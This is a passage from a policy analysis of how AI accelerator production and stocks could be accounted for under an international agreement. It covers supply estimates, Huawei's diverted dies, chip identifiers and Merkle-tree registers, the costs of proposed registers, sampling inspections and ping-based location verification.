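Epoch AI then compares the result with an estimate of world supply. For logic, it divides TSMC's published revenue from each manufacturing process by a likely price per wafer and scales up for other manufacturers. Yield is again a weak point, since assuming 55% instead of 60% raises the estimated number of wafers by 9%.

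Epoch AI estimates that the four companies used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM (by value) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, those made on the 3 to 5 nm processes used for current AI chips. Epoch AI's more detailed quarterly accounts give shares of 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

A regulator should therefore expect the tightest balance at packaging and memory. Most advanced logic wafers become phone and computer chips, and Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined. The 10,000 wafers in the example would be about 0.3% of a year's advanced production and could easily be mislabelled. HBM, by contrast, has few large uses outside AI. In the last quarter of 2025, the four designers took about 97% of it, so almost every missing stack would have left a customer short, though this holds only while HBM is scarce.

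The public figures are still far too coarse to detect the factory in the example. The memory for 15,000 B200s would cost about $43 million, or 0.12% of a $35 billion market. For logic, Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2025 were between 4% and 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In the third quarter, the two estimates differed by about 32,000 wafers, more than three times the factory's total production.

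Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals based on 10,000 simulations and is more confident in its annual totals than its quarterly ones. In about 5% of the simulations for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced, which is impossible. The share was close to zero for CoWoS. When the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in 2025, Epoch AI inferred from Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-off that 600,000 to 700,000 chips were stranded, an estimate that agreed with independent reports.

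The accounts also contain something like MUF. Any supply the four designers did not use goes into a row called "Other", which combines other customers, idle capacity, unrecorded stocks and error. This row rose to 36% of the estimated HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion, then fell to 15% the next quarter. The jump coincided with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI thinks Samsung's sales to China in December alone could explain $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion of it. The accounts showed a large real movement of memory, but identifying the buyers required trade reports.

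### The dies that reached Huawei

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. This is the largest known case of AI dies reaching a forbidden customer, and it did not involve yield. The Ascend 910C uses two such dies, so Huawei had enough for about 1.45 million accelerators. Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips* names Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, as the intermediary. Particle News is an aggregator, so the name needs better support, but its report of TSMC dies inside the 910C comes from a teardown by the analysis firm TechInsights.

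The order would have taken more than 36,000 wafers even if every die had worked, far too many to pass off as scrap. Nobody needed to hide them, because TSMC could have matched every wafer to an order, a delivery and a payment. Its books would have balanced even though the name entered for the final user was false.

A chip accounting system might have caught this by treating the intermediary as a material balance area, which would have achieved much more than inspecting TSMC more closely. At its first stocktake, the intermediary would have had to show either that it still had the dies or who had received them.

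Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks of HBM that also reached China, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Seven million came from Samsung in the month between the announcement of the American controls and the deadline for compliance. They also allege that the suppliers CoAsia Electronics and Faraday later sent non-functional chips with HBM attached, presumably so that the buyers could remove the memory. If that is possible on a useful scale, a failed package still has value, and its HBM should stay in the accounts until it is destroyed.

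### What China makes for itself

Huawei also gets dies from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced contract chipmaker. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm or more advanced nodes to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They believe Huawei is building its own factories, and cite reports that together these could outproduce SMIC.

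Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, according to Epoch AI's central estimate, up from 800,000 in 2025. Measured by operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, the 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's equivalent figure. Another Chinese designer, Cambricon, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* notes that the company has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and needs scarce HBM.

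None of this production is secret. Huawei announces its chips at conferences. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at one in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. But Huawei's output gives some idea of what a determined country could make outside the supply chain that runs through TSMC.

#### Whether memory sets a ceiling

In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected a shortage of HBM to keep Huawei from making even a million accelerators in 2026 unless it obtained more HBM from abroad. They expected ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, to produce enough for 250,000 to 300,000. The table shows that the CXMT forecast fits Epoch AI's later estimate fairly well, but the ceiling of a million accelerators does not.

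| Memory supply for Huawei's 2026 accelerators | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM made in China | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei worked around much of the shortage by designing the Ascend 950PR, a chip that does not use HBM. Its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the HBM version with the same logic dies. Epoch AI considers it better suited to processing an AI model's input than to generating output. An HBM balance would therefore limit how many fast, general-purpose accelerators an undeclared factory could make, but it would miss half of Huawei's units in 2026.

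The ceiling is also likely to rise. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, October 2026) reported that CXMT planned to produce HBM3E, the type used in the B200, with yields of only 20% to 30%. The same wafers give 50% more stacks at a 30% yield than at 20%, so an inspector would learn little about the number of stacks by counting wafers. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes the first output as small.

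Even the present supply of HBM is hard to trace. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, yet Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. An accountant cannot check Huawei's purchases against a supplier's sales without knowing who the supplier is.

#### Whether lithography sets a ceiling

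Lithography machines print the circuits on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Export controls keep these machines out of China. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before 2030, and expects SMIC to be limited to roughly 5 nm processes until then.

SMIC can make 7 nm chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines by using older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones. Patel and colleagues point out that ASML may still sell China a DUV model capable of this. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process Nvidia will use for its next generation. A complete register of EUV machines would therefore restrict the quality of undeclared chips more than their number. To limit the number, a regulator would also have to track DUV machines, which factories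 worldwide use to make ordinary chips.

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That share is very small for a commercial competitor, but 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output would still be about 230,000 H100-equivalents.

#### Secret factories

An undeclared factory would be harder to run than an openly competing one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that a covert factory could not make frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to hold for some years. It would be less reassuring if weaker chips were enough to do harm, since a simpler factory could make them. Even then, they argue, the factory would be easier to find than the small data centres using its chips.

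This seems right for a plant built from scratch. A country that already has many chip factories could more easily run undeclared AI wafers through a declared phone-chip line. Satellite images would show nothing new, so inspectors would need access to the line or its products.

### Article VI of the MIRI draft

Under Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an international technical body would coordinate monitoring of logic and HBM production, testing, packaging and assembly, and would track each new AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Where tracking was not feasible, production of AI chips would have to stop. The United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, could also cap annual production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips before withdrawing from the agreement.

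Members could normally sell each other AI chips, with tracking, but selling the equipment to make them would require the Executive Council's consent, because a factory can go on producing chips for years. Sales of either to non-members would normally be refused. The article doesn't restrict trade between members in equipment for making other advanced chips. This could be a serious gap, because the same DUV machine can print both those chips and AI chips.

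As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh or X-ray vehicles large enough to hold a missile. Dies are much easier to smuggle out than missiles. The 30,000 dies in the worked example have a volume of about 19 litres and would fit in a large rucksack, so the monitoring would have to take place inside the plant. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex still to be written. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests human inspectors, cameras, interviews with employees, inventory audits and records of each transfer of components.

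The main argument that Article VI is feasible is that AI chip production depends on very few companies and plants. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips come from a process that probably only two or three of its plants support. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and ASML is the only source of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that this concentration makes monitoring practicable, and add that governments could halt production if monitoring failed. They assess only technical feasibility, not questions of law, commerce or sovereignty.

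Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging supply chain is an exception. Its computing output is under 4% of Nvidia's, so it does not yet undermine their case, and China would be a founding member with its factories under the same inspection as everyone else's. But it adds plants to the inspection list, and the main attraction of their approach is that this list is short. SMIC, CXMT, Huawei's own factories and several Chinese packaging firms would all need inspectors, and new processes tend to have low, changing yields, which make a false scrap figure most believable. China would also have to agree to halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not track, including those Huawei is building to free itself from foreign suppliers.

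## Chip identifiers and ownership registers

A factory's count of good dies is useful later only if inspectors can still identify each chip. An accelerator carries several identifiers, which different companies add to different parts of the product at different stages.

### How a chip gets its identity

A chip's earliest identifier is the electronic chip ID (ECID). Around the time of wafer test, a machine writes a number into each die by blowing microscopic fuses. The number usually records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer, so no two dies should share one. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit version with fields for each of these. Microchip's *Signature* describes a similar number that software can only read. These examples come from ordinary chips rather than AI accelerators, but the engineering body IEEE included the ECID in a test standard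 in 2013, and the practice is probably common among advanced processors.

An inspector reads the ECID through a few test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package. The tools cost less than $250, according to C.J. Clark, who chaired the standard's working group and ran a company selling test technology (IEEE-USA InSight). In a data centre, taking the server out of service would probably cost more.

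A B200 should have two of these numbers, one for each logic die. Buyers normally see the board's serial number instead. Nvidia prints it on a barcode label (Nvidia, 2023), and administrators can also read it with software or through the small processor that manages the server. Nvidia's software also recognises a UUID for each chip. Staff can use these identifiers to check thousands of chips quickly, but a label can be moved to another board, and a software reading is only as trustworthy as the computer that reports it.

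Anyone who can read a chip's identification number can copy it. A device key avoids this problem because it is a secret that stays inside the chip. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against information the manufacturer recorded. An old answer can't be reused because the random number changes each time. Passing the test shows that a chip holding the right key took part, unless an attacker has extracted the key and is impersonating the chip.

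A physically unclonable function makes a device key harder to extract. It derives the key from accidental differences between the transistors on a die, so the chip need not store the key permanently, and even the manufacturer cannot deliberately make a second die with the same differences. The inspector uses the key like any other device key. Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* describes systems in which factories and packaging plants issue each chip a certificate tied to this kind of physical identity, though such systems need investment and much more coordination between companies. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, would not rely on such functions or signing keys alone when the owner of the chips is a rival state. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras and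 inspections will also be needed for the foreseeable future.

Fuses change in only one direction, so someone with electrical access to a chip might spoil its ECID but could not set it to a value of their choice. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, explains that a forger would have to open each package and alter the silicon with specialised equipment, leaving traces that a laboratory could look for. This would probably be impractical for thousands of chips. However, Cankaya does not say how much forgery would cost per chip, and found no published work demonstrating one of the suggested tests for traces. Spoiling the ECID may be enough for a smuggler, since an inspector who finds a chip with an unreadable ECID would know that something is wrong but could not tell who lost the chip.

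### Committing to the factory's records

These identifiers are much more useful if somebody has a trustworthy list of all the chips that exist. Cankaya thinks TSMC has such a list and should protect it now, before anyone has a strong reason to alter it. Cankaya suggests protecting it with a Merkle tree, which condenses a large set of records into one short string called the root.

The tree relies on a hash function, H, which turns any record into a string of fixed length. Changing one character of the record gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one. For four chips, A to D, TSMC would calculate:

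hA = H(record A), and likewise hB, hC and hD

hAB = H(hA, hB)

hCD = H(hC, hD)

root = H(hAB, hCD)

TSMC publishes only the root. If inspectors find chip C in an undeclared warehouse two years later, TSMC gives them the record for C, together with hD and hAB. The inspectors calculate hC from the record, combine it with hD to get hCD, and combine that with hAB. If the result matches the published root, record C was in the original data and nobody has changed it since. If an employee had altered C's wafer number, hC, hCD and the calculated root would all be different.

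The method works for very large lists because each doubling of the number of chips adds only one string to the proof, and a list of ten million chips would need 24. The method also reveals little, provided that TSMC adds a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Chip IDs follow a predictable pattern, so someone who received hD could otherwise guess record D by trial and error. Cankaya notes that the same technique already protects a public log of more than 2.5 billion website certificates, and argues that it would cost TSMC practically nothing.

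The root doesn't show that the list is complete. If TSMC had made a fifth chip and left it out, the calculation for C would still work. The root also doesn't show how many chips are on the list, which an accountant needs to know for the book inventory. To find out, inspectors would have to see every record, recalculate the root and count the entries. The tree doesn't record where a chip went after it left the factory either.

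Cankaya considers the worry about omitted chips contrived, because somebody would have had to make chips in secret before governments cared about them. This argument is fairly persuasive for past production but much less so for future production, when a register would itself be a reason to keep chips off it. For future chips, the commitment would have to come after physical checks on wafers, rejects and packages, because it can only preserve what the factory enters.

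The title of Cankaya's article also overstates the evidence. Cankaya documents the identifier standard and the detention of three people in Taiwan in August 2025, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets. Cankaya infers from these that TSMC "in all likelihood" keeps a list of chip IDs and that an insider could tamper with it. The article gives no example of anyone altering a production record.

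According to TSMC's *Machine Learning for Quality Management*, the company can trace each die to its position on the wafer and gives every package its own barcode encoding that position and the die's test category. TSMC therefore has the kind of record needed for accountancy of the chips it packages. It is less clear how long TSMC keeps these records, whether they are equally detailed for dies packaged elsewhere, and whether they include the number in each chip's fuses.

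### What a register would record

A chip register has to list every chip made and track each one until it is destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a register to nuclear material accountancy and rates it as feasible in the near term. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight AI treaty proposals and credit seven with a register of chip locations. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), includes a "Global Compute Supply Registry", so it arguably belongs with the others.

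A register that covered the whole life of an accelerator would need roughly these entries:

| Event | What the register records | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Each die's ID and test result | Chip factory |
| Packaging | A package ID, linked to its dies and memory stacks | Packaging plant |
| Assembly | Board and server serial numbers, linked to the package | Server maker |
| Sale or move | Old and new holders, both locations and the date | Sender and recipient, separately |
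| Repair | Any change of board or server | Repairer |
| Retirement | A certificate of destruction | Owner and an official witness |

The links between entries matter because the product changes form. When a packaging plant joins two dies into a B200, the register should close the two die entries and open one package entry. If another plant later reports using one of those dies, the register can reject the report. The die IDs should remain the permanent reference, since a repairer can move a working package to a new board with a different serial number. SC Magazine's *detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* similarly suggests that equipment makers could build identities for boards and systems from the IDs of the chips inside them.

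When the shipper and receiver both report every transfer, the two reports can be checked against each other in the register. Cankaya cites a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which each company signs the chip's ID as it hands the chip over, so neither side can later deny the transfer. The MIRI draft would also require governments to announce any planned transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead. Scher and colleagues would record how many chips are in monitored facilities and how they are connected, which helps show what a group of chips could do together.

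Corrections should appear as new entries, with the old ones left in place. The keeper of the register could publish a new Merkle root every day, so that a government could not quietly change last year's ownership records. The keeper might be a national agency, an international one, an industry association or an independent watchdog, according to an article in Asterisk. Most users would need little access. A company could see its own chips, a buyer could check whether a particular chip was listed as stolen, and only inspectors would need the full list.

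### Three proposals and what they might cost

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the earliest and most complete of three well-known designs. Shavit proposed tracking wafers, dies and chips from the factory to a final owner, whose name would go into a "chip owner directory". The last recorded holder would be responsible for anything that went missing on the way. An international consortium would run the system, because rival governments would all have to trust it. The directory was mainly meant to let inspectors pick chips at random and check what their owners had used them for.

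*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, 2023), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a smaller registry that would cover only exported AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, would register the chips and inspect a random sample. This could start sooner, but it would miss chips that never left the United States and any that disappeared before export.

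In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies begin with a register and add custody records and random audits later. Countries without approved AI regulation would eventually be unable to import large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That now seems too few, because the list omits AMD, Huawei and the three big memory makers.

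Shavit and Belfield discuss cost only in broad terms, but Fist and Grunewald give a detailed budget. They estimate that a pilot would cost under $1 million, mostly to set up the register, and would use BIS's existing inspectors. A full programme would cost about $11 million a year, or $11 for each of the million controlled chips they believed had been exported by 2023. About 90% of this would pay for 33 staff, most of them in offices around the world where owners would send chips for inspection.

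The budget grows slowly with the number of chips. Fist and Grunewald would inspect one chip in 2,000 each year, at about $200 per inspection. By their figures, a stock of 20 million chips would need 10,000 inspections and about $13 million a year. They say the programme could inspect 30,000 chips, but this would cost $6 million for the inspections alone and nearly $17 million in total.

This is still very little compared with the value of the chips, but the itemised budget has no separate line for running the register's software and excludes companies' spending on reporting. It also assumes an inspection rate meant to detect the smuggling of at least 10,000 chips within six months, with 90% confidence. A register that could support a strict limit on digital minds would need to detect the loss of a few dozen chips, which would require far more inspections and so cost more than $11 million.

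Exemptions are another weakness for that purpose. Fist and Grunewald would consider exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, and Shavit would consider exempting individuals, as long as they bought only a small share of all chips. Two exempt purchases of eight H100s each would make the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. A thousand such purchases would put 8,000 chips outside the accounts without breaking any rule.

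### Objections to a register

A complete register would reveal commercial secrets, including how many chips each AI company had bought and where it was expanding. It might also expose TSMC's yield, since anyone with the wafer number and position of every good die could work out how many had failed. SEMI, the semiconductor industry's trade association, quotes one expert who expects sharing such data to be a major cultural and technical challenge. Limiting access to the register would address most of these concerns, but inspectors would still need to see the yield data, which TSMC would most like to keep private.

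Surveillance worries both governments and individuals. Convergence Analysis, a research group, expects American allies to object if Washington makes foreign companies report sales among themselves. It also says the United States has no precedent for requiring such reports, although it could threaten to cut off companies that refused. Having an international body keep the register would reduce this concern but take much longer to set up.

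A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten fears having to register a home server, because old data-centre hardware eventually becomes cheap enough for hobbyists. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft Chip Security Act, an American bill on verifying the location of exported chips, excludes consumer hardware. That doesn't fully address the concern, because old server chips were never consumer products. A register that tracks accelerators until they are destroyed will eventually include chips in private homes, unless it drops older chips and leaves more of the stock unaccounted for.

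The United States traces guns without a general register of owners, which federal law forbids the government to keep. When police recover a gun, a federal office uses its serial number to ask the manufacturer which distributor received it, then follows the sales records to the first retail buyer. This keeps most of the information in private hands, but the trail often stops at that buyer because many private resales leave no record. A similar system for chips could help investigators trace a smuggled accelerator once they had found it, but it could not produce a book inventory, so nobody would know how many others were missing.

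Central records also give power to whoever controls them. A government with a list of every large cluster would know which ones to seize, tax or sabotage. Shavit is concerned instead about the power of companies with huge numbers of chips, and argues that monitoring would make them answerable to the public. Both concerns seem reasonable. A register makes further controls easier, though it cannot itself switch off a chip. Convergence Analysis counts this as a benefit, since governments could later limit how much computing power an organisation may have.

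In November 2026, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said he planned a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Regulating digital minds might well require such licences, so people who object to the register because of where it could lead have some basis for their concern. Dividing control of the records between several governments and requiring a court order for some uses would address that concern better than a promise that the register is only for counting.

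Many doubt that BIS, the responsible agency, could manage a register. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and Fist and Grunewald report that the agency made only about 1,000 checks on buyers in 2021, across all controlled goods. A president could order BIS to create a register, but would normally need Congress to fund it.

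Canada's gun register is a warning about early estimates of what a register will cost. In 1995, the government expected its new system of firearm licences and registration to cost taxpayers C$2 million after fees. By 2002, the auditor general expected the programme's cost to pass C$1 billion within a few years. Parliament abolished the register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012 and ordered the destruction of its records. Chips should be much easier to register, because large companies own most of them and already keep inventories, whereas Canada had to register millions of guns in private homes. But a chip register could be just as vulnerable to a change of government. If a later government destroyed the records, its successor would have to take a new opening inventory, which would miss any chips hidden in the meantime.

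The industry's technical objections look weaker than the political ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could comply, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* say Alphabet already tracks the location of its own AI chips. Checking where a chip is is generally harder than recording who owns it, so companies that can track location can probably also record ownership.

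Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that the Chip Security Act was one of three chip measures Congress might add to its annual defence bill. The act would verify chips' locations through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. A future register could use this evidence, but the accounts would still need records of each chip's manufacture, changes of form and disposal.

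## Checking that registered chips are present

An inspector has to check that the chips listed in the register exist. Reading every chip at a site with 100,000 of them would be slow and disruptive, so the inspector can check a random sample and calculate how many chips could be missing without the sample revealing it.

### How many chips to check

Suppose the register lists N chips, d of them are missing, and the inspector picks n at random. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all of them stay out, so that the inspector notices nothing, is

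β ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

Solving for the sample size gives

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05. With 100,000 chips on the register, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Chips missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 26,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

In the first row, 300 checks are enough because the inspector only has to find one of the 1,000 missing chips. If ten were missing, an inspector making the same 300 checks would find one about 3% of the time.

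Nuclear inspectors use the same approximation, with d as the number of items a thief would have to empty to collect a significant quantity. A chip regulator would have to decide how many missing chips matter. If it chose 16 H100s, the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster, the inspector would have to check about 17,000 of the 100,000 chips.

The formula also explains why Fist and Grunewald could budget for so few inspections in their export register. Checking one chip in 2,000 each year means checking 0.025% of them in six months, which gives a 92% chance of noticing that 10,000 chips are missing, but a 0.4% chance if 16 are missing.

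Sampling is less likely to detect a given number of missing chips in a larger stock, because they make up a smaller share of it. To find that 1,000 chips are missing from a world stock of 20 million, inspectors would need about 60,000 checks, 200 times as many as at the site with 100,000 chips. This is a problem for a cap on digital minds, where the absolute number of hidden chips matters.

### When the formula fails

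The arithmetic assumes that every chip is equally likely to be chosen. Inspectors could save on travel by visiting a few sites and checking many chips at each, but they would be more likely to miss an empty site. Suppose the 100,000 chips are registered at 100 data centres, with 1,000 at each, but one data centre is empty. Checking three chips in every data centre is certain to reveal this. Checking 100 chips in each of three randomly chosen data centres also takes 300 checks, but would find the empty one only 3% of the time.

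Checking a sample of chips works only if nobody moves chips during the count. If an operator has secretly lent out 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and learns in advance which 300 the inspector will check, about three of those 300 will be on loan. The operator can bring back those three and pass. The inspector should therefore choose the serial numbers on arrival and allow little more time than it takes to walk to the rack. An operator with several sites could still drive chips between them, so inspectors would have to visit those sites at the same time and stop shipments until they had finished.

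The test has to distinguish a working chip from a replica. If it detects a replica only half the time, the inspector needs about twice as many checks for the same chance of finding one. With ten replicas and a test that detects a replica one time in five, even checking all 100,000 chips would give an 89% chance of finding at least one.

### From counting to running a workload

The cheapest check is to count the servers or the chips inside them. A convincing dummy can pass this check, and BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes companies that used non-functional replica servers to get through inspections. Scanning the labels is nearly as cheap and catches clerical errors, but it doesn't detect a dummy with a real label.

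Reading the number in the chip's fuses or testing its device key is a stronger check, but neither shows how much of the chip still works.

An inspector can check that a chip is a working accelerator by giving it a task that only a working accelerator could finish in time. For example, multiplying two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns takes about 8.8 trillion operations. At its rated 16-bit speed, an H100 would need about 9 milliseconds, and a processor a tenth as fast would need about 90. Repeating the task for a minute with new random matrices would make the difference obvious.

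The inspector can check the answers without a second H100. If the chip returns C as the product of A and B, the inspector picks a random vector x and tests whether A(Bx) equals Cx, apart from rounding. This takes about 0.8 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

The inspector has to disconnect the server from outside networks so that a chip in another building can't do the work. All eight chips in a server also have to run the task at the same time, because otherwise one working chip could run it for seven dead ones. The computing time would cost very little, but the operator would have to move customers' jobs off the machine first, which would probably limit how often inspectors could use the test.

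The IAEA deals with a similar trade-off by using quick tests on many items to find any that are missing or entirely fake, and slow, accurate tests on a few to find any with part of their material removed. Chip inspectors could scan thousands of identifiers and run a workload on a few hundred chips. However, the larger sample gives no protection against replicas that pass the scan, so the number of workload tests should depend on how many such replicas the regulator could tolerate.

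### Seals and cameras

After inspectors test the eight chips in a server and seal the case, they can rely on that test later by examining only the seal. The 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers, so examining every seal would take less than half the 26,000 checks needed to detect ten missing chips by sampling, without interrupting customers' work.

Seals suit data centres less well than they suit nuclear stores, because technicians have to open servers to repair them. If technicians opened one server in twenty each year, inspectors would have to retest and reseal 625 servers, containing 5,000 chips, which seems manageable. Seals would be easier to use on crates of spare or retired chips, because nobody should need to open the crates between inspections.

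A count assumes that nobody moves chips while it is under way, and cameras at the exits can help check this. They can show that a server left the building but not whether the chips were still inside it, so someone has to compare the footage with the register's transfer records. The cameras don't need to show the inside of the computer room, which should make them more acceptable to companies with secrets to protect.

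### Measuring distance by response time

Inspectors could avoid much of this travel if chips could prove remotely where they are. The most promising method depends on the speed of light, which is about 300 km per millisecond. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times how long the signed answer takes to return. In t milliseconds, a signal can travel at most 300t km there and back, so

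distance ≤ 150 × t km

A cautious inspector would use a limit of 150t rather than the tighter 100t, which assumes that the signal travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A smuggler might use a radio link, which is faster.

If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's answer after 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,200 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen or anywhere else in mainland China.

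Locating a chip by how quickly it responds is hard to fake because a smuggler can delay the response but can't make it arrive sooner. A chip in Shenzhen can therefore appear farther from Singapore than it is, but not nearer. A virtual private network, which makes internet traffic appear to come from another place, doesn't help the smuggler because the detour adds time. Satellite positioning is more precise, but a chip's owner can feed false signals to the receiver.

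#### Accuracy

Internet routes are rarely straight, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. These delays make the distance limit looser but not wrong, so a chip 300 km from a landmark might be able to prove only that it is within 1,500 km. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap. Kohls and Diaz (2022) tested a related method for locating computers on a network and achieved a median error below 100 km.

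That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, except near a border. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 km from China. To show from a landmark in Hanoi that a chip is not in China, its reply would have to arrive within about a millisecond, and the chip might need longer than that just to sign the reply.

An error of 100 km is much more serious for a limit on digital minds than for export control. Export officials mainly want to know whether a chip has crossed a border, but someone could move chips from the declared data centre to a warehouse across town and run unlicensed minds there, and response times wouldn't reveal the move. For accountancy, the response itself is probably more useful than the location estimate, because it shows that a registered chip still exists and has power. A landmark could query every chip at every site within the same minute, so lending chips between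 sites would be pointless.

#### Keys and cooperation

Response time measures the distance to the signing key. If someone extracts a chip's key and puts it on a cheap computer near the landmark, that computer can answer correctly while the chip runs elsewhere. An attacker who controls a landmark can also report false times. The method therefore needs keys that are very hard to extract and landmarks that all parties trust.

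It also requires the owner to install the software, connect the chip to a network and let the messages through. Messages may be missing because a chip has been smuggled, or because it is in storage or in a data centre that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. The regulator has to investigate missing messages and needs the power to do so.

### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five kinds of method for enforcing American export controls: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and the response-time method, which CSET calls ping-based location verification. Feldgoise explained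 the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

They judged each method by whether its results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification passed, because the other methods were not secure enough. Fist and Grunewald's plan to have owners send chips to an inspection office looks much like a mail-in inspection, so this result counts against it too.

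CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods, estimating the cost of each and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification in any scenario. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine ping-based verification with a few physical inspections.

The cost advantage is plausible because a landmark can query 100,000 chips for little more than it costs to query 300. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had earlier estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That figure is probably too low for a system covering every chip in the world, because someone would also have to investigate the chips that didn't respond.

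The sampling formula shows why the combination could work well. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 chips respond and 1,000 don't. Most of those 1,000 are broken or switched off, but ten have been taken. If the inspectors trust the responses, they need to look for the ten only among the 1,000 that didn't respond. About 260 physical checks would give them a 95% chance of finding that at least one chip is missing. Sampling the whole stock would take about 26,000 checks for the same chance.

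However, a single security flaw that exposed many keys would undermine the calculation, because the stolen chips could then be among the 99,000 that answered. Inspectors would have to test some of those as well. Feldgoise also said that ping-based verification has serious limitations, and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. CSET's measure, detections per dollar, is useful for deciding how an export agency should spend a small budget. It is the wrong measure for a regulator who needs to be confident that fewer than ten chips are missing.

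#### What a location leaves out

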